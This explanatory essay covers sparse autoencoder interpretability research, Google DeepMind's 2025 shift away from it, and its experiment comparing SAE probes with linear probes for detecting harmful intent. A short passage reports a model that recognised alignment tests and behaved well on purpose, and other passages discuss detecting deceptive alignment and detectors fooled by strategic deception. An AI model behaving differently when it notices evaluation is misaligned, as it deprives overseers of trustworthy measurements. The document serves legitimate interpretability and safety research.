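# Reallocating Safety Research After Disappointing Results: Sparse Autoencoders and Other Cases

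## Sparse autoencoders and why safety teams invested in them

AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, tends to follow agendas, lines of research that a team pursues over several projects because it expects a particular useful result. Some agendas take years of work and a great deal of computing power but deliver less than the team hoped, and the team has to decide how much of its effort to move elsewhere. One well-documented case comes from Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team studies what happens inside neural networks. In March 2025, the team moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a technique for breaking a model's internal state into pieces that a person can read. Two months earlier, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) had described the family of methods that includes SAEs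 as the most popular of its kind.

### Activations and superposition

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers build on. As Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* points out, researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input, but it is hard to know what the activations mean.

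The obvious unit to start with is the single neuron, which is one position in the list. Some neurons respond to one clear kind of input, especially in image networks, where researchers found neurons that respond to curves, but many don't. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Anyone who used that neuron to detect Korean text, for example, would get many false alarms because it also responds to the other inputs.

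The leading explanation was superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a network stores more features (properties of its input) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, meaning its own mix of neurons. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. The drawback is interference, in which an active feature makes others with overlapping directions look slightly active too. If most features are absent most of the time, few are active together, so interference stays low.

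Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in tiny networks that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network represented the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, as the corners of a pentagon. The same paper said it was very unclear how far superposition explains large networks, and some researchers have since argued that neurons are interpretable after all.

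### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the superposition picture is right, each list of activations is a sum of a few feature directions from a very large set, and the task is to recover that set. Mathematicians had studied this problem for decades as sparse dictionary learning. An SAE is a second, two-layer network that solves it approximately, using little compute. Researchers train it on recorded activations, without labels.

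Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write the first layer, the encoder, as

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

Here **x** is the list of n activations, and **f** is a much longer list of M numbers, almost all of them zero. The function σ does the zeroing, by wiping out negative or small values. The M entries are the SAE's latents, and each one ideally stands for one concept. The second layer, the decoder, then tries to rebuild the original:

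$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of the decoder matrix is the direction that belongs to one latent, and together the columns make up the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by that latent's strength and adds the results. Whatever part of **x** it fails to reproduce is the reconstruction error. Training minimises the loss

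$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second counts the active latents. The number λ sets how much extra error to allow in exchange for one fewer active latent. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy its input using many latents at once, with no individual meaning to each. A very large penalty would turn off all the latents.

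A small example shows the trade-off. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a network that has only two numbers to store three colours. Let red point along (1, 0), green along (−0.6, 0.8) and blue along (−0.6, −0.8). Suppose an SAE has learned exactly these directions, and its encoder scores an input by how far the input points along each one, then sets negative scores to zero.

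When the input is pure green at strength 2, the activations are (−1.2, 1.6). The scores are −1.2 for red, 2 for green and −0.56 for blue. Only the green score is positive, so only the green latent is active. The decoder returns 2 × (−0.6, 0.8), which reconstructs the activations exactly.

Now mix red at strength 2 with green at strength 1. The activations are (1.4, 0.8), and the scores are 1.4 for red, −0.2 for green and −1.48 for blue. Green has vanished from the description although it is there in the input. The decoder returns (1.4, 0), which leaves a squared error of 0.64. A cleverer encoder could have answered "red 2, green 1" and made no error at all, but whether training rewards that answer depends on λ:

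| Description of (1.4, 0.8) | Squared error | Active latents | Loss at λ = 0.1 | Loss at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 2, green 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Red 1.4 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.74 | 1.64 |

The full description has the lower loss when the penalty is small, but leaving green out gives a lower loss when the penalty is large. The activations don't determine the right value of λ, so the researcher chooses it.

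SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. Anthropic penalised the summed strength of the latents instead of their number, which is easier to optimise but also shrinks every strength towards zero. OpenAI dropped the penalty and kept only the k strongest latents for each token. DeepMind's version learns a threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero when its strength is below that threshold.

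### Probes and steering, the cheaper tools

Someone who already knows what to look for can use a linear probe. The researcher labels examples with and without some property, records their activations **x**, and fits weights **w** and an offset b so that **w**·**x** + b is positive when the property is present and negative when it isn't. In the colour example, a probe for green could use the weights (0, 1) and the offset −0.5. It gives 1.1 for pure green and 0.3 for the mixture, so it detects the green that the SAE missed, though blue in the mixture could still cause errors. Fitting a probe takes very little compute once the labels exist. But someone has to supply the labels, and a probe can only look for a property that somebody thought to label.

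Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of some direction to its activations while it runs, or subtracting it. The direction can be a latent's column in an SAE decoder, or the difference between the average activations on two sets of examples. In the best-known demonstration, which used an SAE, Anthropic briefly released a version of Claude with its "Golden Gate" concept amplified. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga recalls that the model then talked about the bridge constantly. Early comparisons with simpler steering were mixed. In its interpretability team's first progress update, in 2024, Google DeepMind reported that directions built from SAE latents sometimes steered better than existing ones, but that in other cases the team struggled to build good ones.

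### Three hopes

Probes and simple steering could already handle known properties with little effort, so SAEs had to offer something more to be worth the work they required. Researchers expressed three different hopes for SAEs in papers from the period, and many held these hopes together without always distinguishing between them.

One of the three hopes was that SAEs would discover things nobody had thought to look for. SAEs are trained without labels, so an SAE's dictionary may contain an entry for something nobody suspected. An auditor could look at which latents activate when a model behaves oddly and find a hidden goal, or trace a strange failure to its source. Elhage and colleagues wrote of catching "unknown unknowns", safety problems that no one had thought to test for. This hope is the least demanding of the three, because an incomplete and imprecise dictionary can still reveal something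 unexpected. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues later based their defence of SAEs on it, arguing that the method is strong at discovering unknown concepts even if it is weaker at acting on known ones.

Researchers also hoped that latents would represent concepts crisply. A crisp latent is active exactly when its concept is present, and turning it up or down has the effect its label suggests. Bricken and colleagues listed uses for such a decomposition, including monitoring a network for a specific feature and changing its behaviour predictably. A safety team might, for example, set an alarm on a "deception" latent or adjust a model's sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

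*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) provided real evidence for this by finding latents for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and bias in a production model, and showing that manipulating them changed what the model wrote. It also warned against reading too much into the existence of such latents, since a model may represent lying because it has read about lies. For monitoring, SAEs compete directly with probes, which can alert a safety team without a dictionary of latents.

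The most ambitious hope was to decompose a model completely. To establish that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone, a researcher has to show that it contains no mechanism for deception, which requires searching the whole model. Elhage and colleagues therefore wanted to enumerate every feature. With the full list, researchers could start to make claims of the form "nothing in this network does X", which no amount of testing on examples can establish. This hope is also the easiest to undermine, because the dangerous mechanism might sit in the reconstruction error.

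Early results on completeness were poor. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced real activations in GPT-4 with the output of their largest SAE and measured how well the model still predicted text. It did about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on an older metric, which compares the harm to the model's predictions with the harm from setting the activations to zero. Zeroing them does so much harm that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

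How much a bad result matters therefore depends on what a team hoped to do with sparse autoencoders. A large reconstruction error nearly rules out a complete inventory of a model's features, but it matters much less to someone who only wants leads to follow up.

### The investment of 2023 and 2024

In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues took a small language model, with one layer and 512 neurons, recorded 8 billion activation vectors from it, and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. They focused their analysis on an SAE with 4,096 latents, eight times the number of neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) had independently presented a similar method a few weeks earlier. Bricken and colleagues also looked for an easily measured quantity that would show whether an SAE was working, but found nothing satisfactory, and this problem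 never quite went away.

It was unclear whether the method would work on large models, and scaling it became, in Anthropic's words, "a major priority" for its interpretability team. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues presented three SAEs trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. In the largest SAE, 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens of text, and only 7% of its latents were dead.

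Both groups found that training loss or reconstruction error fell along a smooth curve as they used more computing power. This probably helps explain why funding continued, since a team could make visible, predictable progress by adding compute. Both groups also said plainly that these measures were proxies for their goal of finding latents that explain what a model does.

DeepMind committed at least as heavily. In its 2024 progress update, the interpretability team's two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing further basic science on them. In August of that year, DeepMind released Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Academic groups could rarely afford to train such a collection, and earlier SAEs on large models belonged to companies that kept those models closed. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of the two smaller Gemma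 2 models and selected layers of the largest. The main release contained more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, and each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

Training the autoencoders took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Recording 8 billion tokens at a single point in the mid-sized model fills about 100 tebibytes, and the team needed recordings from three points in every layer. They calculated that storing the activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost no more than a tenth as much as recomputing them.

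Lieberum and colleagues acknowledged that probes and steering vectors require far fewer resources. They called SAEs an immature technique, listed "validating or red-teaming" the whole approach as an open problem, and noted that the field had no agreed measure of an SAE's quality. So at the height of the investment, the researchers working on SAEs knew that nobody had yet shown the method to be useful for practical work. By the end of 2024, one of the Gemma Scope researchers was reviewing the evidence and the method's biggest problems in a workshop talk, *Sparse Autoencoders* (Nanda, 2024).

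### What a team can move

An agenda of this size commits people, computing power and the team's public advice. The computing power that went into Gemma Scope can't be recovered, but the finished SAEs remain available and take few resources to use. The team still has to decide who works on what and which training runs to fund. Advice is harder to measure than people or computing power, but it may matter more than either. The essayist agarriga attributes much of the popularity of SAEs to Neel Nanda's charisma and to the many excitable young people Nanda was mentoring. If that is right, a public change of mind by the same people could redirect more work than the team itself ever did.

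To deprioritise an agenda is to move most effort away from it without declaring it worthless or closed. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that they were doing this with SAEs. They turned towards comparing versions of a model with each other, studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and interpreting models that reason at length before they answer. They also speculated that the field as a whole had put too much into SAEs, so the announcement was also advice to other teams. Yet they kept SAEs as a working tool and wrote that they were "not committing to giving up". They could imagine returning to SAEs for a particularly important and tractable research direction, or if someone made significant progress on the method's core problems. Google later released Gemma Scope 2 in 2025. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes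 it as covering the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

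## Testing the agenda on a practical task: DeepMind's experiment

### What the usual scores measured

For most of 2024, DeepMind's team judged a new SAE by how faithfully it reproduced activations at a given level of sparsity, measured as the average number of active latents per token. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), the paper that introduced the SAE design in Gemma Scope, mainly measures fidelity by delta loss, which is how much worse the model predicts the next token when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction instead of its real activations. It also reports the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activations. To compare designs, a team trains several SAEs of each design at different levels of sparsity and plots the error against the number of active latents. One design is better than another if its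 curve shows less error for the same number of active latents.

DeepMind's design matched or beat two rivals on fidelity when tested on Gemma 2 9B, a model with about nine billion parameters. But Lieberum and colleagues found little difference between the three designs when human raters judged how interpretable individual latents were, so the gain in fidelity had not produced latents that people found easier to understand.

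*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of eight tests for SAEs, gives an extreme example of how this can happen. An SAE with no limit on its size could have one latent for every list of activations the model could ever produce. Each input would switch on exactly one latent, and the reconstruction would be perfect, so this SAE would rank first on any plot of fidelity against sparsity. But it would be useless, because it would only be a lookup table with a separate entry for each input.

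Real SAEs are far less extreme, but they show some of the same tension. When Karvonen and colleagues enlarged their dictionaries from about 4,000 latents to about 65,000, reconstruction generally improved, but most designs got worse at keeping separate concepts in separate latents. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow concepts at the same time. It reconstructed activations slightly less well than the leading designs but did best on five of the eight tests, so a team choosing by reconstruction would have passed it over. Karvonen and colleagues still regard the fidelity curve as necessary but not sufficient.

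In 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reported a trial on artificial activations built from known features, which let the researchers count how many features an SAE had found. Three of the four leading designs found only 7–9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

Researchers also scored how readable the latents were, but this score was flawed too. Usually, a language model looks at examples that activate a latent, writes a description, and then uses the description to predict where else the latent will be active. The SAE's score is the average over its latents. Smith and colleagues describe a degenerate SAE that would score very well. Nearly every latent responds to one particular pair of adjacent tokens, which is easy to describe, and a handful of unreadable latents do all the reconstruction. The handful hardly affects the average, but most of the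 latents active on a real sentence would be unreadable. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting a score that weights each latent by how often it is active.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's reliance on these scores as one of several "significant tactical errors" and estimated that progress had been much slower than it could have been. The team had made some basic progress, such as showing that SAEs still worked on frontier models, but it could not tell from a score what SAEs could do. Perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody expected to achieve it. If a new design cut the error by a tenth, nobody could name a task that the improvement had made possible. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda called the metrics "pretty mediocre" and admitted to having learned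 little in the first half of 2024.

These are judgements in hindsight, from people who had already changed course, but the argument doesn't depend on how things turned out. The fidelity curve compares SAEs only with other SAEs. Progress along it could not have shown whether SAEs deserved years of work, because that required comparing them with whatever else the team could use for the same job.

### Choosing the task

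The ambitious uses of SAEs were years away, so the team wanted something it could check immediately. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with the hard problems, they should already make possible something that was difficult without them. The team therefore looked for a downstream task, which is one that a person can describe without mentioning interpretability. An example is finding out whether a user wants to do harm, as opposed to explaining 90% of the variance.

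Smith and colleagues had three criteria for the task. It had to be objectively measurable, so that enthusiasm for the method couldn't bias the result. Other people had to care about it, which ruled out puzzles that researchers invent because their tool happens to solve them. Within those limits, it should be a task where SAEs might plausibly have an edge. The last criterion makes a negative result more informative, because a method that does badly on a task chosen to suit it probably won't do better elsewhere. It also makes a positive result less informative, and they acknowledge that one success might not carry over to tasks that weren't chosen this way.

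The team also set a fairly generous standard for success. Ideally, SAEs would beat a well-built baseline, but coming close would also count in their favour if they worked in a genuinely different way. Even if they failed, the team would have a task for measuring later SAEs.

The team had described a version of this experiment about seven months before it published the results. When Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope in August 2024, they listed open problems for others to work on. One heading was the use of SAEs on real-world tasks "compared to fair baselines", and its first entry was detecting or fixing jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

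### Proxy tasks and how they mislead

By the end of 2025, the Google DeepMind team had started calling tasks of this kind "proxy tasks". A proxy task is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real safety goal, which the team calls a North Star. The real goal usually concerns future models, so nobody can test it directly. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they notice a test, a proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model that shows it. The team chose the word "proxy" partly as a reminder that the task is not the real goal. It considers a proxy task good if success would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to that goal.

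One goal behind the SAE experiment was to detect deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. The experiment used detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt as a substitute task. Both tasks require reading something abstract from a model's activations, and there are many example prompts for which the correct answer is known.

A proxy can become a poor measure when people optimise for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes openly that it ought to lie. The detector could score very well on a benchmark full of such statements and still miss a model that deceives strategically.

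A proxy can also fail because the models change, even if no one tries to game it. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well on purpose when it noticed one, so the tests had been measuring how well it could recognise them. After researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

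Sometimes the measurement is flawed even when the task sounds practical. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six of the scores in SAEBench. One of them starts with a biased classifier, such as a profession detector whose training examples of doctors were all men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the SAE latents most closely tied to gender. A better SAE should score higher. Chanin saved copies of several SAEs during training and found that, with 500 latents switched off, the score fell as training continued, so choosing an SAE by this score would mean preferring an untrained one. At a more usual setting of 10 latents, the score still fell for two of the four SAEs in the main comparison.

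The most reliable score in the audit was a form of sparse probing, in which researchers build a classifier from a few latents and test how well it detects a known property. It covers 113 datasets, compared with five in the older version. When Chanin repeated the measurement on the same SAE with different random seeds, accuracy with five latents varied so little that a difference of 0.008 between two SAEs would be meaningful. Even this score did not reliably separate close variants of one design, but that matters less for DeepMind's experiment, which was meant to compare SAEs with a different method. The experiment also used a form of sparse probing, the type of test the audit found most reliable.

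Harmful intent has its own weakness as a proxy, because researchers can collect thousands of indisputably harmful prompts but nobody has a comparable collection of moments when a model was secretly plotting. Only the linear probe depends on labels, so a test with plentiful labels favours it in a way that the real problem might not. The significance of the result is disputed. Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, doubts that even a perfect SAE would have won.

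Teams also differ on when to use a proxy task. According to Google DeepMind, Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic finds objective tasks useful as a final check on an insight but not much help during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

### What the team predicted

Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to do particularly well at detecting harmful intent in kinds of prompts the probe had never seen. They reasoned that a probe can pick up three kinds of patterns from its training data. Some are noise, accidents of the particular examples, which a probe will ignore given enough data. Others are true signal and hold everywhere. The dangerous ones are spurious correlations, which hold throughout the training source but not elsewhere. If every harmful example in a collection happened to end with a bracket, a probe could score perfectly by looking for brackets, even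 on fresh examples from that collection. The mistake would show up only on data from another source.

An ordinary linear probe, which the team calls dense, can put weight on every number in the activations, so it has plenty of room to absorb small spurious cues. A sparse SAE probe works from the latents and may use only k of them:

$$s = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i f_i, \qquad |S| = k$$

Here f_i is the strength of latent i, and S is the small set of latents that the probe may use. If the SAE separates the activations into clean concepts, the latents that best distinguish harmful from harmless prompts should represent concepts like danger or violence. A probe limited to a few of these latents would have to leave out the minor cues. The team therefore predicted that the dense probe would do at least as well as the sparse probes on familiar data, where its flexibility helps, and that the sparse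 probes would do better out of distribution.

The prediction assumes that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few basic concepts and that the SAE has found those concepts. Smith and colleagues later became less confident in the argument and were unsure whether even an ideal SAE should perform better. At the time, though, it was a clear prediction that the data could contradict, which the fidelity curves had never provided.

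### The data and the probes

The team used Gemma 2 9B IT, which Google tuned to follow instructions. The label depended only on the user's intent, so a harmful request still counted as harmful even if a jailbreak got the model to comply.

Openly harmful requests would have been too easy to tell from ordinary ones, so the team made some of the prompts harder to classify. It wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, most of which asked the model to play a role. It also made harmless prompts that look harmful by adding an instruction to do something innocent with the text of a request, such as counting the words. A probe that only detects alarming words would misclassify these prompts.

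To change the distribution, the team switched both the sources of the prompts and the disguises:

| | Training and validation | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | HarmBench, a public benchmark | AdvBench, another public benchmark |
| Harmless requests | Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions | Innocent prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Four | Two others |
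| Innocent rewrites | Two | Two others |
| Number of examples | 4,046 for training, 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

Where the jailbreaks varied in strength, DeepMind used the weaker ones for training and put the stronger ones in the unfamiliar set, which made the test harder. The dataset had 8,910 prompts in all, a tiny amount of data compared with the billions of tokens used to train Gemma Scope.

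A probe can read any layer at any token, so the team had to choose both. Layer 20 of the network's 42 gave the most reliable results. For the token, the team compared taking each latent's or probe's highest value anywhere in the prompt with reading only the marker that closes the user's turn. Taking the highest value was generally best, but reading the marker alone worked about as well, perhaps because the model combines information about the whole prompt there.

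To choose the latents for a sparse probe, the team ranked them by how much their average strength differed between harmful and harmless training prompts and kept the top k. It also tried fitting a classifier to all the latents with a penalty that drives most weights to zero, then refitting it on the latents with nonzero weights. Both methods gave similar results. The team tested single latents and values of k from 2 to 50.

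DeepMind also trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Nobody would use this probe in practice, since the original activations are available, but it helps diagnose why a sparse probe fails. A sparse probe might fail because it uses too few latents. A probe on the whole reconstruction doesn't have that limit, so if it also falls short, the SAE must have lost or distorted some of the relevant information.

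The team scored the probes by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, give the most intuitive definition, which is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. For n₊ harmful prompts with scores s_i and n₋ harmless prompts with scores s_j, this is the share of pairs in the right order:

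$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+\, n_-} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}[\,s_i > s_j\,]$$

Suppose a probe scores three harmful prompts at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three harmless ones at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a harmful prompt with a harmless one, and the harmful prompt scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.5). The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC has the advantage of not requiring a threshold for raising an alarm, but for the same reason it leaves out part of what matters in use. A monitor that reads millions of prompts, very few of them harmful, can raise many false alarms even with an AUROC close to 1.

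### The results

The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 out of distribution. Even with unfamiliar sources and new disguises, it put only about one pair in a thousand in the wrong order. Smith and colleagues had not expected such a simple tool to do so well on a seemingly complicated concept. They suggest that AI companies could use linear probes right away as cheap monitors for unsafe behaviour.

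Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training set. No latent in the dictionary cleanly represented harmful intent, although the best one in an SAE further trained on chat data performed nearly as well as the linear probe in some cases.

Adding latents helped a great deal, but Smith and colleagues are inconsistent about how many it takes. They write in their post's summary that sparse probes can fit the training set with about 20 latents, and in the results section that five or more already close most of the gap to the linear probe. These could be separate thresholds for a full and a nearly full fit, but the team doesn't reconcile them.

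With enough latents, the sparse probes were nearly perfect on new examples from the training sources. Contrary to the prediction, they did clearly worse on the out-of-distribution set, while the linear probe's performance barely dropped. The sparse probes must have relied on patterns that held for the training sources but not for the others, which using a short list of clean concepts was supposed to prevent. If they had overfitted to individual examples, they would also have done poorly on new examples from the training sources.

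The probes on the reconstruction help to narrow down the cause. The table gives the linear probe's AUROC on the original activations, followed by the amount that a linear probe lost, apparently also in AUROC, when the team trained it on an SAE's reconstruction instead:

| | Training | New examples, same sources | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the original activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
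| Loss with the original Gemma Scope SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss with an SAE finetuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar data the losses are negligible. Out of distribution, the original SAE lowers the probe's AUROC by 0.048, more than 25 times the loss on new examples from the same sources. The AUROC would then be about 0.95, meaning that the probe would rank roughly one pair in twenty in the wrong order. So part of the problem lay in the SAE itself rather than in the limit of k latents. The information the SAE discarded was hardly needed to tell HarmBench from Alpaca, but it helped the probe recognise harmful intent elsewhere. Similarly, in the earlier colour example, a probe could still detect the green that the SAE had left out. A researcher who had checked only the familiar data would have concluded that the reconstruction was good enough.

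The linear probe's success limits what the experiment can show. The probe scored 0.999, which left sparse probes almost no room to do better. They could have matched it, and the team would have counted even a near-tie in their favour, but they could not have shown a clear advantage. The team had picked the task because it expected an ordinary probe to struggle with unfamiliar prompts, but the probe handled them well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these SAEs added nothing as detectors of harmful intent, and weaker evidence about tasks where linear probes do badly.

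### Giving the SAEs a better chance

The first results disappointed the team, which suspected that the SAEs had been trained on the wrong data. Gemma Scope included SAEs for the instruction-tuned model, but Lieberum and colleagues had trained them on ordinary documents wrapped in chat formatting, not on replies the model writes in conversation. If harmful intent appears mainly in chat, the SAEs might not have learned a latent for it.

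The usual scores had not shown this to be a serious problem. When Lieberum and colleagues tested SAEs on real chat replies, those trained on the untuned model damaged the chat model's predictions only slightly more than those trained on the chat model itself. They compared less favourably on the fraction of variance unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that instruction tuning adds some new features that matter for chat but have little effect on predicting the next token. If so, delta loss, which measures the damage to predictions, was nearly insensitive to the kind of feature that the harmful-intent task needed.

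Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data only, and also finetuned the existing Gemma Scope SAEs by training them further on chat data. Both methods improved the probes by about the same amount. Finetuning was quicker, so they used the finetuned SAEs for the main results, including the comparison with linear probes. They estimate that finetuning closed about half the gap.

The team then varied how they finetuned the SAEs. They started some runs from SAEs for the untuned model and others from SAEs for the tuned one. They also started finetuning from an earlier point in training, so that the total matched the training of an SAE trained only once. They reset a share of the latents to random values, in case the existing ones already represented other concepts and could not adapt, and they added the prompts from the probing task to the finetuning data. None of these changes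 made a clear difference to the probes as long as the SAE was trained on real chat replies in some form. The team found this odd and said their setup might be too noisy to show small effects, which a larger set of prompts might have revealed.

Finetuning seems to have helped less with lost information than with the sparse probes. It closed about half of the gap for sparse probes but reduced the out-of-distribution loss on the reconstruction by a little under a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039. Finetuning may have gathered what the SAE already captured into fewer, more relevant latents and recovered only a little of what it had been dropping. This is only a guess, because the two figures measure different things.

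These efforts make the negative result more convincing. The wrong training data can't explain the whole gap, because half of it remained after the team corrected the data. The improvement also shows that training choices can matter a lot, so the experiment leaves open how much more of the gap a better SAE might close.

### Debugging the data

SAEs did have one clear success, which was helping the team find a flaw in its data while preparing the experiment. In an early version, the researchers looked at the latents that best separated the harmful prompts in HarmBench from the harmless ones in Alpaca. One of these latents seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked the data and found that the harmless set included questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions.

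A classifier could therefore have scored well by treating questions as safe, but it would have failed on harmful requests phrased as questions. The two sets also had other accidental formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets. The team standardised the format of both sets to remove these cues before running the experiment.

The latents made this easy because each one comes with examples of the text that activates it, so a researcher can read down a short list and notice any that are unrelated to the task. A linear probe's weights are a long list of numbers with no labels. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the question marks if they had used only linear probes, unless they had read through the data by hand. Because the flaw is in the data, the method also doesn't require an SAE for the model that a team wants to monitor. Researchers can look for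 the flaw with Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope before they train a probe on a larger model.

Kantamneni and colleagues had similar success using SAEs to find faults in datasets. In a well-known dataset for judging grammar, one latent picked out ungrammatical sentences labelled "grammatical". In a dataset of human and AI writing, latents revealed that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. But the researchers then found the same faults without SAEs, by running an ordinary linear probe over a large body of general text and looking at the examples that scored highest. If a probe for AI writing reacts most strongly to full stops, the top examples will show it.

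SAEs weren't strictly necessary, though they may still have been the better tool. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, lead researchers Subhash and Josh report that the work was considerably easier with SAEs, partly because a public website already displays the latents with examples. They also expect the simpler method, a linear probe, to miss some faults. A probe combines all its cues into one score, so its top examples mostly reflect the strongest cue. A spurious pattern that is only the second or third strongest might never show up, whereas an SAE can give it its own latent.

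This success fits the first of the three hopes for SAEs, that they would find things nobody had thought to look for. Nobody on the team had suspected the question marks. But as Smith and colleagues point out, the discovery was about a dataset, and the hope had been to find surprises inside models.

The discovery also helped the linear probe, the SAEs' competitor, because the team trained both kinds of probe on the cleaned data. Without the cleaning, the linear probe would presumably have learned to rely on question marks and brackets and done worse on unfamiliar prompts. Some of its 0.999 score may therefore be due to an SAE. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this slightly tilted the comparison against SAEs, but they give no score for a linear probe trained on the uncleaned data, so readers can't tell by how much.

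The sparse probes also had the clean data and still generalised worse, so the result stands as a comparison between two detectors. But the scores don't measure the help an SAE can give before anyone trains a detector. To measure that, the team could have given one group of researchers the raw data and an SAE, given another group the same data and only simpler tools, and compared the probes the two groups produced. The second group might have found the question marks anyway, by the method Kantamneni and colleagues used, but only if it had thought to look.

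## Weighing the result with those of other groups

The harmful-intent experiment alone did not make DeepMind's team change course. Smith and colleagues called the result disheartening but "not enough to pivot on", and pointed to what other groups had found at about the same time. Most of those findings were also bad for SAEs, but a few were good, and the team had to decide how much weight to give those few.

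### Probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested 113 concepts, whereas DeepMind had tested one. Each concept was a yes-or-no question about a piece of text, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B and the Gemma Scope SAEs, with probes that could read 16 or 128 latents. The researchers compared these probes with five ordinary methods, from logistic regression (a standard way to fit a linear probe) to small neural networks, and tried ten settings for each method.

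Kantamneni and colleagues designed the comparison around someone who already has a set of methods and wonders whether to add another. This person trains every method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and scores it on separate test data. The researchers ran this procedure with the five baselines alone and again with SAE probes added. The difference between the two test scores measures how much the SAE probes helped. They called the design a "quiver of arrows". It guards against lucky results. Gemma Scope contains hundreds of SAEs, so a researcher who tried many of them and reported the best test score would find some wins by luck.

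With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers had expected little here, since an ordinary probe has all it needs. They hoped SAEs would help where a good probe is hard to learn, and tested four such conditions:

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
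| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver of arrows | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver of arrows | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Worse on average |
| Shifted inputs | Eight datasets with altered test examples, some of them translated | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Worse on average |

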